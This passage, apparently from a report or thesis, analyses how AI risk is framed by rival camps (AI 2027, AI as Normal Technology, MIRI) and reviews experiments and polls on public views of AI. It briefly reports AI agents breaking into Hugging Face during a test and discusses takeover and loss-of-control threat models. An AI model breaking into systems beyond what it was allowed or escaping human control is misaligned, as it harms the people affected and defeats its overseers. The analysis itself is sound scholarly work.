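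The texts still have something narrower in common, because each presents one kind of remedy as nearly the only hope and its rivals' remedies as useless or harmful. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe this as the logic of a critical juncture, where everything depends on one radical step. The belief that so few options remain deserves scrutiny, and it could be true for one camp and false for the other two.

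### A separate species

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggested that the opposing camps share a different assumption. They wrote that utopian and dystopian visions of AI "have a common tendency to treat it akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They prefer to compare AI to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but have no goals of their own.

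The dystopian half of this claim is easy to confirm, since MIRI says that extinction requires only that a superintelligence behave "like a new intelligent species that is indifferent to human life". Andreessen's manifesto fits the utopian half less well. Jones quotes him as writing that "the lightning works for us", and Oldenburg and Papyshev note that he presents AI as a multiplier of human intelligence. So he is a utopian who sees AI as a tool. He is a prominent counterexample, but one counterexample doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who described only a tendency.

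Dropping the picture of AI as a species changes what people should worry about. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe many steps between a more capable AI and any effect on society. Companies must turn the model into a product, people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each step is slow and gives somebody a chance to intervene. They therefore favour *resilience* over attempts to stop AI development. Resilience means preparing institutions to absorb and repair harms that nobody can predict.

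Narayanan and Kapoor also reject technological determinism, and they use a forecast as an example of why. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted how the world would change up to 2026. They call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say he got the direction of social change wrong, which he conceded.

Their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, has looked weaker since July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which is hard to reconcile with the claim unless connecting a system to a live network counts as deployment. Perhaps it should, but then much of what companies call development is also deployment.

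### "Our biggest disagreement with them is paradigmatic"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that also appeared in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon far surpass their makers. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and called the main disagreement "paradigmatic". The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which models would become so capable that any argument about what AI can't do would be out of date.

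This makes the two positions hard to test against each other, because each side's answers convince only people who already accept the picture behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that slow institutions will limit what even a very capable AI can achieve. The AI Futures Project answers that a superintelligence could help its owners influence those institutions, for example by getting bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design can't remove an obstacle that lies outside the system.

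The two teams also interpret the same facts differently, much as Fleck would have predicted. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety limits the pace of progress wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project notes that a teenager learns to drive in a few months and concludes that the delay occurred because AI learns inefficiently from data, which may improve. On medicine, the teams cite different evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hospitals have good reason to adopt AI slowly, citing a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The AI Futures Project looks at what individuals use rather than what institutions buy, and cites a survey in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

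The camps don't agree on what to call the thing in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think *intelligence* is too ill-defined to compare across species, and would rather talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People gain power from their tools, including AI. The AI Futures Project likes a joke paper that uses the same style of argument to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since nobody can say whether a long thin snake is larger than a person. Size is vague at the margins, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The joke is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but a weaker one to the claim that power matters more, because a jumbo jet with a pilot in it is under human control.

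Narayanan and Kapoor say that Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027* and on the reply, looked for the cruxes in the wrong place, since self-improvement is central for him but a side issue for them. They add that their thesis seems almost tautological to many of its supporters, and that contradictory worldviews can each seem that way to the people who hold them. This comes close to describing a background assumption from the inside. But either side could also use it to dismiss every objection as a misunderstanding, and some parts of the dispute can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers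 at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against one's interests, so this result doesn't refute the prediction, but the prediction now looks less safe.

### What the two teams agree on

In November 2025 the two teams published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen et al.), which lists eleven points of agreement. The list grew out of a workshop that July, where some of the coauthors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist outside both teams, wrote the first draft.

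Some of the agreements are beliefs about the world and others are forecasts. About half are policy conclusions, which the teams reach through different reasoning. The article uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Agreement | Kind | Where the teams differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Belief | The *AI 2027* team thinks AI may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
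| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Belief | Narayanan and Kapoor think it would mean their view had failed |
| 3. Most existing benchmarks will soon be too easy for AI | Forecast | How much a high score tells anyone about real work |
| 4. In 2029 AI may still fail at simple chores, and strong AGI will probably not exist | Forecast | The *AI 2027* authors agree only barely; their median dates run from 2030 to 2035 |
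| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Belief | Whether something far bigger follows soon afterwards |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved, so nobody should rely on it alone | Belief and policy | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI |
| 7. AI should not control critical systems | Policy | The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, with strong proof of safety |
| 8–10. Audits and transparency help; governments need expertise; the spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Policy | Little stated |
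| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad | Policy | Whether an explosion is likely at all |

None of these is strictly a background assumption, because both teams wrote them down. The first two nearly follow from the definition of strong AGI. If a system can do everything people do, life will not go on as normal, and until such a system exists, people will still have work that AI can't do. The fifth is more substantial. Both teams start from the belief that AI will transform society, and a critic who thinks most talk of AI is hype would want to argue about that before anything else on the list.

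The opposing camps can agree on policy without sharing a belief. Someone who thinks a fire is very unlikely may still want a smoke alarm, and Narayanan and Kapoor can likewise oppose a secret intelligence explosion without expecting one.

Forecasts that both teams share can't settle the dispute either, even when they turn out well. Both teams thought AI might master the third version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzle environments that people find easy, by 2027 or 2028. In March 2026, the best AI score was about half a percent. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7 percent on its like-for-like test in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This progress doesn't favor either team's view, because both had thought it possible.

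Lifland and colleagues say they still disagree wildly about the long term. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, a different group disagreed enormously about 2100 but much less about the next thousand years. Together, these results suggest that the dispute is concentrated in the decades between the near term and the far future, though the participants and questions were too different to combine into a single trend.

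The joint article's form may have favoured one side. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that forecasting what happens by a given year makes sense only within their opponents' worldview, yet the article devotes its first half to such predictions. They also signed on to the advice that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and be careful how much trust and power they give it. That could describe an untrustworthy agent, but an engineer can also decline to trust a bridge, so the advice doesn't show that they see AI as a separate species. It does show how easily language about agents mixes with language about ordinary technology.

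### More than two camps

The idea of opposing camps may be part of the problem. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the supposed war between AI ethics and AI alignment, which flared up after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The paper capitalises Ethics and Alignment to mark them as stereotypes, in which the Ethics camp cares about social harms that are already happening and the Alignment camp cares about extinction.

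Bristow and colleagues think some of the differences are real. The deepest is probably over how likely AI is to escape human control, a risk that Alignment takes seriously and Ethics considers negligible for the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in their values. Alignment tends to be utilitarian and to count future generations, while Ethics prioritizes people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

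But people also disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether AI companies threaten democracy, whether releasing models openly is dangerous, and how much control developers have over the technology's direction. A person's view on one of these questions doesn't reliably predict their view on another. Someone might fear both extinction and corporate power, or neither. Bristow and colleagues list a dozen or so further groups that fit neither stereotype, from open-source programmers to people in the majority world (the countries where most of humanity lives).

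Narayanan and Kapoor might object, since they warn that people who mix their worldview with that of *AI 2027* risk ending up with an inconsistent hodgepodge. But they also say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one set without the other. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes a critic who finds the economic evidence consistent with AI being a normal technology, but thinks the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justify extraordinary government action.

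Bristow and colleagues mapped the literature rather than conducting a survey, and they withheld some references to protect the people involved. So they can show that mixed positions exist but not how many people hold them.

They also propose that Ethics and Alignment both seem to believe in *path dependence*, the idea that flaws people build into AI now will be hard to remove later. This is nearly the opposite of the belief in a predetermined future that Oldenburg and Papyshev found, since today's choices would not matter if the future were predetermined, but they matter more under path dependence. A belief in path dependence would also explain why all sides sound so urgent, without making any of them fatalists.

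### Gentleness and mothers

Some people in the existential-risk camp have tried to change its frame. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, published the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* in the first half of 2024. He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and lived among them in Alaska until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith takes the danger of the bear seriously, but he also thinks there was something right in Treadwell's gentleness. He asks whether people could treat AI with some of that gentleness without being naive.

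Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have argued that a very powerful agent with slightly wrong values would create a world that people would find worthless. In one of the essays, Carlsmith applies this argument to humans, whose values also differ slightly from one another. If small differences are fatal, we should be just as afraid of any person who gained that much power. If we aren't, because people with different values have found ways to live together, then tolerance, fair bargaining and respect for boundaries might also help with AIs.

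In terms of Entman's four functions, Carlsmith largely keeps the definition of the problem but changes the moral judgement. He suggests that people might be able to wrong an AI, and he treats the human wish to control the whole future as part of what needs explaining. He expands the remedy to include treating AIs decently as well as safely. He still assumes that AI will be an agent, perhaps a superhuman one, and he relies on that assumption more than MIRI does, because there would be no reason to be gentle with AI if it were only a tool.

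Geoffrey Hinton made a blunter proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said people would not be able to keep AI submissive once it was much cleverer than they are, and that developers should instead try to give it something like maternal instincts. His reason was that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know, technically, how to give AI such instincts.

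Hinton makes a real change to the remedy by replacing control with care, but he also moves humans from boss to infant, which is an uncomfortable change of status. Fei-Fei Li, another eminent AI researcher, told CNN that she disagreed with this framing and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Babies have little of either, and their dependence is supposed to be temporary.

The proposal to give AI maternal instincts keeps the premise of a superhuman agent and leaves the technical problem unsolved. MIRI had already written that developers are unlikely to be able to give a superintelligence a deep and lasting care for anything worthwhile, and compared current training methods to teaching a tiger not to eat you. A trained tiger has learnt what happens when it bites, but it hasn't come to care whether you live. Installing maternal instincts in an AI would require solving most of what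 MIRI means by alignment.

### Three candidates

The first condition of the three-part test is that no participant disputes the assumption, so applying the test requires a list of participants. A reasonable list is MIRI, Andreessen, DAIR, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the AI Futures Project.

**Inevitability** fails the first condition. DAIR explicitly denies it, Narayanan and Kapoor make rejecting it a core premise, and MIRI asks governments to prevent the outcome it predicts. The weaker claim, that we can foresee where AI will lead if nobody intervenes, also fails, because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's social effects can't be predicted.

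**AI as a separate agent** is not an assumption that all the camps share, either. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are informed, reject it, and Andreessen writes as though technology simply does what people want. None of MIRI, the AI Futures Project, Carlsmith and Hinton disputes that advanced AI would be an agent. Denying it would change the question from what the AI will want to what people will do with it. The assumption is therefore shared within one camp but disputed in the wider debate, as the split answers to Field's survey showed. It isn't hidden, because MIRI defends it at length, arguing that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, though Hinton's proposal starts from it without defending it.

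The camps do not all treat **risk as the main question** either. Andreessen writes about growth, and his idea of a disaster is too little technology. DAIR's principles are about whom research should serve. Narayanan and Kapoor give the economy and jobs as much weight as safety. Risk looks like everybody's main question partly because of how scholars select their material. Oldenburg and Papyshev, for example, sorted their three camps by how each assesses risk, so they had chosen risk as the question before they compared the camps.

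A much smaller assumption is a better candidate than any of these. Lifland and colleagues define alignment as training AIs to behave in a way that fits "our values and expectations", and neither team asks who "we" are. Asking would change the problem from how to align AI to whose wishes should count when people want different things. Bristow and colleagues raise this objection to the word *alignment*, which they say overlooks the choice between individual and collective preferences and the difficulty of combining them. The "our" therefore meets all three conditions. However, people writing a list of agreements have little reason to reopen a definition, and any of them might have an answer if asked.

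## How do members of the public think about AI, and can a new frame change their views?

Most people already have ideas about AI before a researcher or campaigner talks to them. They get these ideas from films, from work and from using chatbots. Anyone who offers them a new frame is competing with the ones they already use.

### Four mindsets

The most detailed account of what Americans bring to the subject comes from FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social problems. It drew on earlier interviews with the public and then tested messages on 8,255 people. Its researchers wanted to know how people get from a fact about AI to an opinion about it, and they describe four cultural mindsets:

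- *AI as innovation.* Technology exists to make life easier, so it is basically good, and AI is the latest convenience. People who think this way picture chatbots and digital assistants, and overlook the scoring systems that help officials decide where to send police patrols.
- *AI versus humans.* AI is humanity's rival. It will take people's jobs and make them lazier, duller and worse at relationships. It also seems to run by itself, so the people who build and use it drop out of the picture.
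- *AI as a consumer product.* AI is a luxury that some people can afford and others can't. This makes it hard to see how a system could harm someone who never bought anything.
- *Bad actors, not rigged systems.* AI itself is objective, so if it does harm, somebody must have misused it. The remedy is to stop that person, and regulating the industry seems beside the point.

The "bad actors" mindset is nearly a complete frame in Entman's sense, with a problem, a culprit and a remedy. It also treats AI as a tool, while "AI versus humans" treats it as something closer to an agent. FrameWorks stresses that one person can hold several mindsets at once. Someone might enjoy a chatbot's recipes and also worry that AI will replace her, so if she gives a pollster contradictory answers, she has not necessarily been careless. Some of the experts in Field's survey also combined beliefs from the tool and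 agent views.

This list of four mindsets is selective. FrameWorks paid particular attention to mindsets that get in the way of what specialists want the public to understand, and those specialists cared mostly about bias and social power. A campaigner worried about AI takeover would probably have listed different obstacles, such as the belief that people can always switch an AI off. People may also know more than the mindsets suggest. When the researchers asked 250 people to define AI in their own words, one of the four common themes was that humans create AI and have to program it, though another was that AI is a sentient, autonomous entity.

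### Metaphors and second-hand descriptions

In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative American sample over twelve months, and grouped them under 20 dominant ones. They used language models to score how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. Over the year, the average scores rose by 34 percent for human-likeness and 41 percent for warmth. The metaphors and scores explained about a fifth of the variance in people's trust in AI.

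The metaphors people choose for AI can reveal assumptions that a rating scale would miss. Calling AI a thief implies that it has a victim and has done wrong, while calling it a tool leaves both questions open. But a single word is also ambiguous. Someone who calls AI a thief may mean that it takes jobs, copies painters' styles or takes private data, and each of these problems suggests a different remedy.

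People also learn about AI from newspapers, social media and relatives who work on it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied this wider conversation using 371,312 newspaper articles, about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three recurring debates. The debate about method is over whether experts should build knowledge into AI or let its abilities emerge from data and computing power. The debate about mind is over whether AI is a tool or something like a coworker. The debate about morality is mostly over whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

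This evidence comes from journalists, verified account holders and data scientists, who don't represent the public. It does show what the public hears about AI, and how little the professionals agree. One told the researchers that calling AI a coworker was a "marketing ploy", while another was willing to call a chatbot an "early proto-entity".

In the debate about mind, people tended to place AI on a single line from tool to coworker. On such a line, the human becomes less independent as the machine becomes more so. Specialists in human-machine interaction use at least two scales, for how much the machine does by itself and how much the person does, and both can be high. The single line reflects the same assumption as the "AI versus humans" mindset, and this assumption may be hard to change because everyday language has no convenient word for a system in which both the person and the machine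 do a lot.

Parts of a frame also get lost as it passes from person to person. One interviewee, Meera, told her family only that she sells data for money. Anthis and colleagues worry about a more harmful omission, in which a campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and governments must therefore regulate the industry, but investors hear only the first part. In support, they cite Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning about AI, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

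### The gap between experts and everyone else

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from a set of 71 that included "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall.

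The experts felt more positive about the scenarios than the public did, and thought them more likely, less risky and more beneficial. The two groups largely agreed about AI that makes medical diagnoses and about criminals' use of AI, but disagreed more about AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions.

They also weighed risk and benefit differently, with experts giving risk less weight relative to benefit. This matters for anyone who hopes to close the gap by informing people. Suppose that an expert and a layperson agree that some use of AI scores 6 out of 10 for risk and 6 for benefit. If the expert counts benefit double and the layperson counts them equally, the expert will approve of it and the layperson will be undecided. They have no fact left to explain to each other. (The numbers are invented, but the direction of the difference is what Brauner and colleagues found.)

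Their literature review gives another reason to doubt that more knowledge would simply make people calmer about AI. One team found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, while others found that technically competent people trusted it more.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one scenario, because 119 experts rated 15 scenarios each, which gives only about 25 ratings per scenario. These experts were academics who study AI, and in Field's survey academics were much less worried than safety researchers. A study that recruited its experts from alignment teams might well find the opposite gap on takeover, with experts more worried than the public.

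### Four attempts to change people's minds

Besides FrameWorks, three teams have published tests relevant to whether a new frame can displace the ones people already have. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported theirs in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for messages that would get people to act. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

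| Test | People | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 US adults, July 2022 to March 2023 | A random group that read no message | Published shifts of about 2 to 7 percent |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and Britain | Random groups that saw different headlines | More concern about catastrophe, no less about present harms |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people in the US, October 2025 | Each message against 17 others | Existential risk ranked last of six themes |
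| Kestin and Soares | 89 members of one audience, March 2026 | The same people an hour earlier | Average probability of disaster up from 50.5 to 56.9 percent |

Only the FrameWorks experiments and those of Hoes and Gilardi assigned people at random to different messages. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except what they read, so any difference in their answers must come from the reading or from chance. A ranking shows only which message people prefer. A before-and-after survey shows that answers changed, but not whether the argument or something else that evening changed them.

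All four teams took their measurements in the same sitting or straight after the event, so they didn't test whether any change in views lasts. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because someone who wants to change how the public understands AI presumably wants a lasting change.

### What people say after thirty seconds of reading

In the FrameWorks surveys, people read one short message for at least 30 seconds and then rated a series of statements. The researchers tested 32 messages in three waves, with an average of roughly 225 readers per message. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

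Some messages changed people's views. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5 percent compared with the control group when a message described AI as echoing the interests of powerful people, but by only 1.75 percent when it described AI as echoing society's biases, without mentioning power. Comparing AI to an amplifier cut the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4 percent. Two messages about the people behind AI reduced the belief that it doesn't need humans, one by 4.4 percent and the other by 6.2 percent. The largest published change, 7.2 percent, came from one of two messages based on the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out".

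These shifts are small. Seven points on a 100-point scale is less than half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree". They look even smaller given how closely the messages, which FrameWorks Institute published in a methods supplement, matched the survey questions. One message about human involvement included the statement that "AI doesn't work without the people who design, test, and use it", and the survey then asked readers whether AI needs humans to help it function. Likewise, people who saw the "garbage" messages read that biased results cause real harm, mostly to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and were then asked whether biased AI harms racial and ethnic minorities, among other questions. Some of the effect must come from people repeating what they had just read, and even so, most people's answers hardly changed.

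Chance may account for a few of the results. The researchers made nearly 200 comparisons, testing 32 messages against the control group on at least half a dozen outcomes. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about ten of those comparisons would look significant even if no message had any effect. Findings that fit a pattern are stronger. For example, the two messages on human involvement pushed the same belief in the same direction.

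### How FrameWorks calmed fears of takeover

FrameWorks bases its claim about takeover on a different kind of evidence, focus groups and interviews. The institute advises communicators to define AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and then to add that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. FrameWorks reports that participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day "take over" were "seemingly reassured" by hearing this, and that the conversation moved on from what the institute calls unrealized dystopian concerns.

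The surveys had no question about takeover. The closest was whether AI can develop a consciousness. FrameWorks also published no effect size for a definition on its own. The finding therefore depends on six focus groups, with 36 people in total, and short one-to-one interviews, neither of which had a comparison group.

The interviews in August 2024 can't isolate the effect of the definition either. Every message interviewees read began with the sentence about patterns and consciousness, then went on to corporate power, biased data or human rights. Some interviewees may have stopped talking about takeover because the sentence reassured them, and others because the rest of the message gave them something else to worry about. Politeness could also play a part, since people may feel silly bringing up takeover when a researcher has just told them that AI isn't conscious.

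FrameWorks acknowledges that its definition of AI, which tells people that AI lacks human feelings, may also strengthen their belief that AI is objective and free of error. FrameWorks therefore recommends always combining the definition with an explanation of how people and biased data shape AI's results.

### Last in the ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which messages about AI would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used *maximum difference scaling*, in which people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages from a pool of 18. The pool had three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

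Jobs ranked first, and the topic of children also scored well. Existential risk had the lowest average score. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method prevents people from calling everything important, which they tend to do on ordinary rating scales. But the scores are only relative, so they show how the 18 messages compare with each other, not whether any of them would lead people to act. The study had no control group that saw no message, and it didn't give participants the chance to sign a real petition.

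Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls around 60 percent of people say they worry about losing control of AI, despite its low rank. In a survey of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the authors work, 57 percent were concerned about jobs and 60 percent about relationships. Concern about losing control is therefore about as common, but it seems less likely to make people want to act. The authors suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they have never experienced. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler possibility is that people who fear extinction can't see how a petition would help prevent it.

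In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This complicates the result for jobs, because a theme can rank first for making people act and still lead them to retrain rather than take political action.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the average for its theme. Better messages about extinction might have scored higher, though probably not high enough to overtake those about jobs.

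### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the existential-risk camp often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments, meaning they had published their hypotheses and methods in advance. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

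The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. Throughout, present harms worried people more than extinction did. A small study could easily miss a drop in concern about present harms, but with 10,800 people a sizeable one would have been hard to miss.

This finding is compatible with the ranking, where existential messages did worst, because the two tests measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi let people worry about as many things as they liked, while Trippenbach and colleagues made them choose, so a message about extinction can raise concern and still rank below a message about jobs.

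The difference also limits what the PNAS result shows about distraction. A person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software, and a newspaper's front page has limited space. The critics were complaining at least partly about this competition for institutional attention. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that one worry displaces another in people's minds, but they didn't test whether one issue displaces another in politics and the press.

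### An hour at Harvard

At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience had 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

Before and after, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose among seven bands, and the median answer rose by only one band, from 50 to 70 percent. The average rose by about six points, and 61 percent of the audience chose the same band both times.

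Newcomers to the topic were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who said they had heard a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised it and one lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but concede that two people are very few. The pattern is also less reliable because the organisers asked about prior exposure only after the event, and someone who has just heard a surprising argument may conclude that she can't have known much about the subject before.

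The audience was unusual. Its median answer before Soares spoke was 50 percent, while AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. About half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. The authors acknowledge these limits and add that people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous survey. A future organiser could easily improve on this by allocating seats by lottery and sending the same questions to the people who lost.

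### When two frames meet

In most of these tests, people saw one frame without competing messages. Outside a survey, they may hear on the same day that AI only finds patterns and that an AI agent has gone out of control.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman, two American political scientists, examined competition between frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). In one experiment, on a proposal to limit urban growth, people who read only about preserving open space became more favourable to the proposal, and people who read only about its economic costs became less favourable. People who read both of these strong arguments ended up with opinions close to those of people who had read neither. When a strong frame competed with a weak one, the strong frame had more influence on opinion, even when the weak one was repeated.

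Timing changes this. In a later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the message they heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message held on to their opinions better.

Neither study was about AI, but together they suggest how to read the results above. The FrameWorks effects of 2 to 7 percent are probably close to the largest a short message can produce, since participants heard no opposing arguments. The no-consciousness definition seemed to calm people, but that effect might not last past the next news story about a rogue agent. The Harvard audience heard both sides, which makes its shift somewhat more impressive, but Soares spoke first and the moderator raised objections as questions for him to answer.

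### Persuading people and showing them something

Chong and Druckman distinguished strong frames from weak ones by asking people how persuasive they found them. Elsewhere they add that a strong frame need not be a good argument and can be built on exaggeration or lies. The disease problem illustrates the same point without any lies, since the rewording changed people's choices without giving them new information about the disease.

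A revealing frame lets people notice something they had missed and can then check for themselves. A survey of people's beliefs can't show whether a frame has done this, because that depends on whether the beliefs are true. For some beliefs this hardly matters, because everyone who knows the subject agrees. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Nate Soares would both accept that AI's results are not always accurate, and a message that leads more people to say so has corrected a mistake.

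FrameWorks and people who hold the agent view would disagree about takeover. FrameWorks treats the idea of AI as an intelligent being that poses an existential threat as a misconception, and counts a fall in fear as better understanding. People who hold the agent view would count the same fall as an error. MIRI argues that a capable system pursuing the wrong goal is dangerous, and a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything. A chess program, for example, plays to win even though, as far as anyone knows, it has no inner life. So even if the definition is right that AI isn't conscious, it doesn't follow that people can control it.

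FrameWorks could fairly reply that some participants may have feared takeover only because they pictured a resentful mind inside the machine, and that learning there is no such mind should remove that fear. But if AI could take over for other reasons, people who lose the fear may be in more danger, because they will be less cautious. Correcting their picture of the machine doesn't establish whether those other reasons exist.

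The Harvard study has the same problem in reverse. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they took as a sign of greater clarity. Newcomers gained the most confidence. Someone who holds the tool view would say that an hour with a persuasive speaker had left the least informed people both more frightened and more certain. FrameWorks interpreted a fall in fear as learning, while Kestin and Soares interpreted a rise that way, and each result agreed with what the organisation behind the message already believed.

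Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk is real and serious, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because this could win audits, testing and liability rules that would also guard against catastrophe. They don't claim that the risks to jobs and children are the most important. Their approach may be sound political advice, but it would be an odd way to find out what the public has overlooked, since they chose the themes partly because people already cared about them.

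A better sign that a frame has helped people see something new is that they come up with ideas it didn't contain. FrameWorks has one modest example from interviews in which people heard AI compared to an amplifier of society's biases. They went on to suggest regulation, more training for programmers, media literacy lessons and notices on systems that use biased information, although the text used in the first round of interviews hadn't mentioned any remedies. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many people would have thought of these things anyway.

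## Do people in different countries see AI risk differently?

Most participants in the framing experiments were American, which is typical of the field. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. More than a quarter dealt with the United States, only about a tenth compared countries, and artificial general intelligence was almost absent. International surveys mostly measure how people feel about AI in general, so they reveal little about what people in different countries think about losing control of it.

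### Concern and excitement

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across these countries a median of 34 percent were more concerned, 16 percent were more excited and 42 percent were equally both. The table gives the answers for eleven of the countries, along with the shares of people who had heard a lot about AI and who trusted their own country to regulate it effectively.

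| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Heard a lot about AI | Trust own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 47% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% | 45% | 37% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 22% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 3% | 34% | 22% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 18% | 74% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% | 12% | 54% |
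| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 51% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 53% | 41% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% | 36% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 14% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 21% | 55% |

These figures don't divide neatly into East and West. Germans and Japanese gave almost identical answers, while Italians were far more concerned than Germans. Israel and South Korea were the only countries where excited people outnumbered concerned ones. Pew did not survey China, the country people most often have in mind when they talk about cultural differences over AI.

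Worry about AI can also change faster than a culture does. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. That 15-point rise is as large as the gap between Britain and Nigeria in the 2025 survey. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026).

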